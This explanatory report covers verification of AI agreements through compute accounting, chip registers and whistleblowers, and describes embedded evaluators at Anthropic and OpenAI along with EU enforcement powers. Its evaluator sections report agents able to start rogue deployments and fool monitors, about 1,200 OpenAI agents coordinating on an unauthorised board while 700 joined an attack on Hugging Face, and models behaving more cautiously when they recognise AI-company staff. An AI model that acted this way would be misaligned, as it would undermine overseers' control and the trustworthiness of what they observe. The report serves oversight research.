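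Utilisation is the hardest number to determine. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If the chips in the example ran at 31%, they did almost exactly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no computation is unaccounted for. An operator under suspicion could always claim that its software was inefficient.

Inspectors could assume that all declared work ran efficiently. The data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. At 40% utilisation, the declared jobs need about 5.6 million of them, which leaves 1.6 million unexplained, as much as 2,300 chips would provide in that month. Under this rule, operators could no longer explain the gap by saying that their declared jobs ran inefficiently, but honest operators with poor software would also come under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help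 such operators reach the expected efficiency, but acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology, which rival states may not want to do.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

Here P is the power in watts, and E is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. E changes with the type of calculation, the amount of data the chip moves and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also often repeats calculations instead of storing the results, so a chip may perform many more operations than the declared model requires.

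Baker and colleagues' remaining option is to compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Inspectors could learn that pattern by running the job on similar chips, though someone would have to check that a different job couldn't imitate it.

Measurement errors that seem small at one site can hide a lot of computation across a country. A million chips working at the same rate would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so a 10% error could hide 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the amount of training computation above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the errors at 100 equal sites were random and independent, they would mostly cancel, reducing the error in the national total from 10% to about 1%. But if the sensors erred in the same direction everywhere, an operator that discovered this could hide computation within the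 margin of error at every site.

### Asking the people who would know

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal an undeclared computation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If 287 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will. With only 20 people, the chance falls to about 18%. It could be even lower in practice, because a government would probably choose those 20 for their loyalty and keep them under surveillance.

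A whistleblower programme could improve the odds of detection. Employees under surveillance can't safely use their own phones or computers to report violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run a secure office nearby. The agreement would require relevant staff to visit regularly, for the same length of time whether or not they had anything to report. There, employees could check the company's declarations about their own work. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that a project they had worked on was missing from the declarations.

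Financial rewards may also encourage people to report undeclared computations. The US securities regulator awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. A programme could discourage false accusations by paying only when other evidence confirmed the report.

Interviews could also catch people who never meant to reveal anything, because large groups struggle to keep a false story consistent. A small group with time to rehearse might still avoid detection. Governments could start interviewing staff without new technology. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them because they would be too easy to abuse.

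National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations to find undeclared computations, and they don't need the suspect's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. However, an agency may be unable to show other states its evidence without exposing its sources. States without strong agencies would have to rely on the main rivals watching each other.

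Researchers disagree about how far inspectors can rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective and can check a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues think they may be too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves but could provide a useful second check quite quickly. The more cautious view seems right for a state that can hand-pick and watch its staff. But evading the hardware checks also requires people such as chip designers and data-centre technicians, each of whom is another possible witness.

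AI could weaken these methods by reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that projects would still need some people, including managers and data-centre staff, but a typical project might eventually need 20 people where it once needed hundreds.

### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Inspectors have to find a building before they can meter it. Satellites, infrared cameras and electricity records can help, but these methods work best on large sites that nobody has tried to hide. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an early open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, too little to make a building stand out. Later training runs use far more, but an operator can spread the work over several sites. Climate simulations and other heavy computing can also look much like AI work from outside.

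Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips instead of searching for buildings, because every secret data centre needs these chips and few factories can make them. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities were producing the relevant generations of chips in 2023, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced ones.

A chip register would give each chip an identity and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask to see them. As with false training segments, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of detecting a 1% gap, such as 10,000 chips missing from a register of one million. If the register held ten million chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips.

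The register would start with a large gap because companies have already sold millions of chips. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could still trace many of them, but some would probably remain unaccounted for. Smuggling before the register began would leave more chips unaccounted for.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away:

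maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check the locations of chips worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

A data centre also needs builders, cooling equipment and a power supply. Hiding it from satellites may require unusual construction and more contractors, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to learn about it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a useful supplement, even though a careful builder could avoid being detected by them.

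### Sending inspectors before the technology is ready

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. If chips can't reliably report their own location, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These inspections could begin as soon as states agreed to them.

Inspectors could also limit what chips can do without learning what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Fast connections inside each group would let it run a model, but its connection to the outside would be too slow for it to join a large training run.

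Limiting how fast groups of chips can send data to each other hinders training but still lets the chips answer questions, because training moves far more data. A group limited to one megabyte a second could still send about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. But if groups training a trillion-weight model had to share an update of two bytes per weight, a single exchange would take two million seconds, or 23 days. Even if the developer compressed the update a hundredfold, the exchange would take more than five hours.

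Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could impose such limits with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing the operator's code. Ansari is more cautious, because new training methods need much less communication and because nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

Ansari rates how close the other measures are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Deployable" means the basic technology works, though the mechanism might still miss a state that was trying to hide something.

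| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable | Takes a lot of staff and can't watch continuously |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable | Don't cover chips that companies run for themselves |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for finding large sites; near-term for recognising AI work | Can't identify AI work without other evidence |
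| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Chip register | Near-term | Needs reliable identities for chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | Someone might build equipment to fake the signals |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Newer training methods need less communication |
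| Operation counters secure enough for a treaty | Requires research | No working prototypes |

In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues asked what states could verify under unfavourable conditions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses. They still concluded that many kinds of agreement were possible. States could already verify some simpler ones in 2025, such as an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared project.

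Rules about what data centres compute were harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't do it in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and governments are unwilling to let rivals examine them.

The parts of such a system would be ready at different times. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. New on-chip features would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and then replace enough of the old ones. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one kind of add-on, a secure processor that checks an AI chip's memory against its declared job, could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years.

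Several months seems optimistic for a complete system. Nobody yet knows how to interpret the devices' data reliably, and Harack and colleagues' scheme also needs a neutral, trusted data centre to analyse it. The estimate makes more sense as the time needed to produce the devices once governments have agreed on a design.

Waiting could also make monitoring harder. Ansari points out that registers and secure chips are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips. If China and others build independent supply chains before these measures are in place, there will be more factories to monitor, and the countries that now dominate production will have less power to insist on monitoring.

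### When less computation is enough

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation, so models with a given ability can fall below a fixed threshold over time. If the computation needed for a certain dangerous ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in four years. That is less than the 10% error in the earlier example, so a single data centre could train the model in a month without an obvious gap in its accounts.

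Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but this would cover more universities and small companies and eventually require more precision than the sensors can provide. Some researchers instead want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because ordinary frontier models use more computation every year. A higher threshold would spare many developers unnecessary work, but it would exclude more small, efficient models.

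Baker and colleagues accept that inspections can't permanently prevent access to a particular AI ability. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments learn about new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If governments needed more time, they could also agree to limit chip production and perhaps large experiments on new algorithms, though this would be costly. Ansari adds that thresholds will need to be supplemented with tests of what models can do. Such tests help only with models that inspectors know about.

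### Training spread over many sites

If developers can train a model over ordinary internet connections, they no longer need one conspicuous data centre. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

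A state that wanted to hide a prohibited run would have a strong reason to split it across data centres, even at some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may also have to monitor fairly small data centres, since several with around 5,000 chips each could work together. This would make inspections more expensive and extend them to more organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

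A chip register would help inspectors detect undeclared computations, because they could tell that a chip was missing no matter where its owner had moved it. Cloud companies would also need to share information, because a customer could otherwise split a computation among several of them so that none saw enough to report. Baker and colleagues concede that hardware-based checks would fail if people could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. They hope whistleblowers or intelligence agencies could still expose a project with so many participants, although the owners might not know what their devices were helping to train.

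Ansari cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This is a strong argument against policing every use of AI, but a weaker one against a scheme limited to thousands of specialised chips, at least while frontier training still needs them.

### Risk that arises after training

A model can become more capable after training if it spends longer reasoning, tries a problem many times or gets better tools. In a later survey of how to govern inference, Ansari observes that the main training thresholds do not account for these gains. A task that would otherwise need a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might be possible with one trained with 10²⁴ and much more computation per answer.

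Compute accounting has the advantage of covering everything the chips do, not only training. The missing 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example might have been used to run a model rather than train one. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly two operations per weight, so the same computation could have produced about 12 trillion tokens. A government could use that much computation to run a very large number of AI agents on cyberattacks or secret research.

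However, accounting can't show that a small amount of inference is harmless. Scher and Thiergart propose protecting the weights so well that they can't leave a particular data centre, and watching that data centre closely. Inspectors would then know about every use of the model, provided nobody had already copied the weights.

Inspecting data centres is not enough to monitor the use of open-weight models, because developers can't recall them and compressed versions may run on consumer hardware. Inspectors would probably also miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

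For models that are already public, the realistic response is to prepare for their misuse, for example by fixing vulnerable software. An agreement could do more about future releases, because developers have to train a model before publishing its weights, and inspectors could monitor the data centres where they do so. States could also require the model to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release.

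## What do independent evaluators see inside AI companies today?

By the end of 2026, a few outside evaluators could test unreleased models, read internal documents and question staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They work there by invitation, and the companies can remove confidential material from what the evaluators publish. Their work is the best evidence so far of what someone working inside a frontier developer can find out and what the developer will hold back, though it falls well short of an international inspection.

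### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from time-limited audits of one system to continuous checks that would withstand deception.

At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in existing practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. An AAL-3 auditor makes still fewer assumptions, and an AAL-4 auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

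Suppose a company claims that it tested a model for biological-weapons risk before its staff began using it. An AAL-1 auditor might read the test report and repeat the test. An AAL-2 auditor might also compare the report with the release records and interview the people who ran the test. If the company had forged the records and coached the staff, both auditors could reach the wrong conclusion, but an AAL-4 auditor would have to catch the forgery.

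That would take tools nobody has yet, such as ways to prove how a developer trained a frontier model or to reliably account for everything a data centre ran. It would also take new institutions, and Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme and a body to supervise the auditors. They also want early trials of the upper levels at the most advanced companies, and audit findings that expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic in-depth reviews, while software would continuously monitor whatever changes quickly.

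### The September pledges

According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators with non-public access have typically worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down and that embedded evaluators confirm they had done so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" that month, according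 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
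2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company gets only a limited time to redact material that would harm critical interests such as security or intellectual property.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators, for example by suing them or cutting off their funding.
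5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run or work for organisations that do such evaluations, so they were partly setting the terms of their own future work. The conditions are still sensible, and they are a useful standard for judging what the companies later offered.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 8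 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may tell the team anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer never intended.

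Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a risk question really depends on them.

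This exception could matter a great deal because an evaluator who didn't know the architecture couldn't check compliance with a limit on how much a model computes between written tokens. The evaluator would also find it harder to judge how much the model could work out without writing anything down.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR's team also has to keep its work from other METR staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but presumably leaves fewer people who can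 check the team's reasoning before it publishes.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve what newer evaluators publish while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. This means that newer evaluators, who might be the most sceptical, start with the least freedom to publish.

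### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, assigning a defined task to each of four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning that a model covertly acts against its developer's intentions. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. In the first stage, they will see selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, the behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo had earlier argued for a similar assessment of a training run.

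METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, will examine OpenAI's post-training alignment tests to see what they leave out, according to ITPro.

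Goodfire has a different role, in which its interpretability researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff fix problems, though the company will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. The work could make the models safer, but it isn't an audit, because it mainly serves the developer.

OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are much stricter than Anthropic's. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

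Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. (OpenAI and Apollo call this confirmation an "attestation", but it is unrelated to the signed hardware records of the same name.) Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning from the monitoring system. If Apollo finds the warning and the manager's reply in the records, it can report this. If the exchange was spoken, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

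There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since it stops an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact. However, an employee with bad news has to trust that OpenAI won't work out who the source was when the evaluator asks it to confirm the story.

| | Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | Roughly equal to the company's risk teams, without architecture | Selected models, data and records that bear on four claims |
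| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Staff may share as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI |
| Publication | Full editorial control | No company veto | Apollo's own conclusions, but staff statements need confirmation |
| Redaction | Time-limited, to protect critical interests | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
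| Comment on redactions | Public disclosure of terms and access | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic has come close to meeting Amodei's pledge, at least for METR, but OpenAI has not yet met Altman's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but says it does not provide employee-level access. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI responds that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

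OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the Forum's second condition, because it has brought in four organisations with different expertise. A narrow task also makes an evaluator's work easier to check. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that readers will be able to tell whether Apollo has settled them, whereas a team free to look at everything can more easily publish a report that reaches no clear conclusion. But the worst problem may lie outside all of the chosen tasks.

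### What evaluators have found so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what non-public access can add. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

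A second review focused on a difference between what Anthropic published and what it told METR. In its published August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was true, but it gave readers little sense of how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

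For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent four weeks assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It wanted to find out whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment.

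METR's David Rein, who worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found agents with very broad permissions, computing jobs that ran outside the monitoring system, and monitors that a model could easily trick. He also found that the models were still too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage. The second finding could go out of date much faster than the first because it depended on the models of the time. METR published the report in May, two months after the assessment ended. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. That was a different kind of event, but it shows how quickly a judgement about what agents can do may need revising.

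OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both published reports on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could examine the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

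Investigators can reliably count agents and messages from logs if the logs are complete. The motive is less certain, because METR inferred it partly from what the agents wrote, which may not reflect their real reasoning. The investigators also arrived after the event and depended on the records that survived. An investigation of one attack also cannot show how common such behaviour is. California's attorney general has since alleged, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

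METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the most closely guarded evidence so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff saw data on training compute and unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

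Part of the estimate came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

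Access also helped METR discount weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An outsider who saw only a leaked screenshot of a poll might have concluded something very different.

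### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

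METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can work closely with a company and remain independent. After years of working closely with Anthropic, METR told the public that the company's evidence was inadequate, and later that it may have crossed its own warning threshold. However, the six-person team only began its work in October, so these reviews are weak evidence of how it will behave after a year inside the company. Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to see how they could get it without some risk of befriending staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Rotating the evaluators, as bank regulators do with their examiners, would also help.

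Financial ties create a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This business relationship alone would seem to disqualify Accenture under the Evaluator Forum's first condition.

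Anthropic's defence is that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but neither exists yet. This is fair but incomplete. The company could have begun with an evaluator that wasn't a major customer, and a month later it did give deeper access to one that takes no money from it.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free credits (tokens) for using their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that choose whom to let in. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement, which made it more independent but gave it far less to examine.

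### When the company can remove the evidence

For METR's November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its conclusions freely, together with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about what the missing material shows. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Other independent experts, who might well have read it differently, can't examine it.

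Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument and doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial interest in secrecy, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each reason explains. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

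Redactions have mattered less in other cases. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, the company made five redactions. METR (2026) assessed each one and judged that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had described four passages as intellectual property, but METR noted that one of them was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that it knew of no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it had marked.

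The right to comment on redactions therefore has some value, because it lets an evaluator distinguish a trivial cut from a damaging one, but it does not restore the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. At least one reader outside the company could then check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence.

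### Small teams and large companies

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Evaluators who can see everything an employee can see also receive an employee's share of documents, test results and incident reports, and he expects a small team to spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic had compared its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

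METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. In the Hugging Face case, one investigator who spent a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. METR published its report a little over five weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. With so little time, a small team has to sample the records, search them for keywords or let an AI model do much of the reading.

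AI models can help evaluators, and METR used most of the free tokens it received from Anthropic to analyse data. Those tokens were probably for Anthropic's own models, in which case part of the audit relied on a product of the company being audited. This hardly matters for plotting benchmark scores, but it would matter more if evaluators used a model to search the records for signs that similar models were deceiving their developer.

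An embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account might see somewhat better behaviour than a customer would. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models tended to give more cautious answers and reason at greater length when they thought they were talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person.

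Krell still preferred the programme to nothing and suggested treating it as a pilot. A small team can do good work on a narrow question, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey, but it is much less likely to notice a problem that nobody told it to look for.

### Credit that an audit has not earned

A company can cite its evaluators to reassure customers, investors and governments even if they had too little access to justify that reassurance. METR has tried to correct the impression that it officially oversees all the leading companies and would speak up if anything alarming happened. The word "embedded" makes this misunderstanding more likely because it is used for both METR's broad access at Anthropic and Goodfire's technical help at OpenAI.

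Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating what they couldn't examine. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess. The assurance levels would also help if evaluators used them, because a government would learn much more from "AAL-2" than from "independently evaluated".

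METR's work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, including broad internal access and scrutiny of the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's assessments give strong access to particular training runs and monitors but a narrower view of the organisation. Neither programme is close to AAL-4. In its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, in 2025, METR had to assume for many claims that the company was answering in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Evaluators have since gained more on-site access and wider permissions, which make such deception harder to sustain, but a developer could still pass while keeping a second model on servers unknown to the evaluators.

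## Which public bodies can require AI developers to open their systems?

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has the strongest powers over frontier models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand a model's weights and source code, though so far it has only sent written questions. American and British testing bodies mostly depend on developers' consent, and no international body can demand anything from a developer. The non-government evaluators METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them.

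| Body | What it may demand | May it test a model? | May it enter premises? | What it may impose | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, over general-purpose models | Documents, source code, weights, access to the computers that host the model | Yes, under certain conditions | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal from the market | Any developer that offers its model in the EU |
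| EU AI Office, over products that a developer builds on its own model | Records, explanations from staff, access to the product | Yes | Yes | Fines | Can search premises only inside the EU |
| New York State, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety plans, incident reports | No | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Large developers whose models operate in New York |
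| US government, under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing by force; early access by arrangement | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | No | Nothing | Depends on the developer |
| UK and US testing institutes | Nothing by force | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | No | Nothing | Depends on the developer |
| UN scientific panel, UN Global Dialogue, US–China incident channel | Nothing | No | No | Nothing | Governments and experts share what they choose |

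### What the EU can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models increase in steps. It can first require documents, such as technical descriptions and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, it can examine the model itself. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, take the model off the market.

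The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an examination when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has obeyed the law, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may appoint independent experts to do the work.

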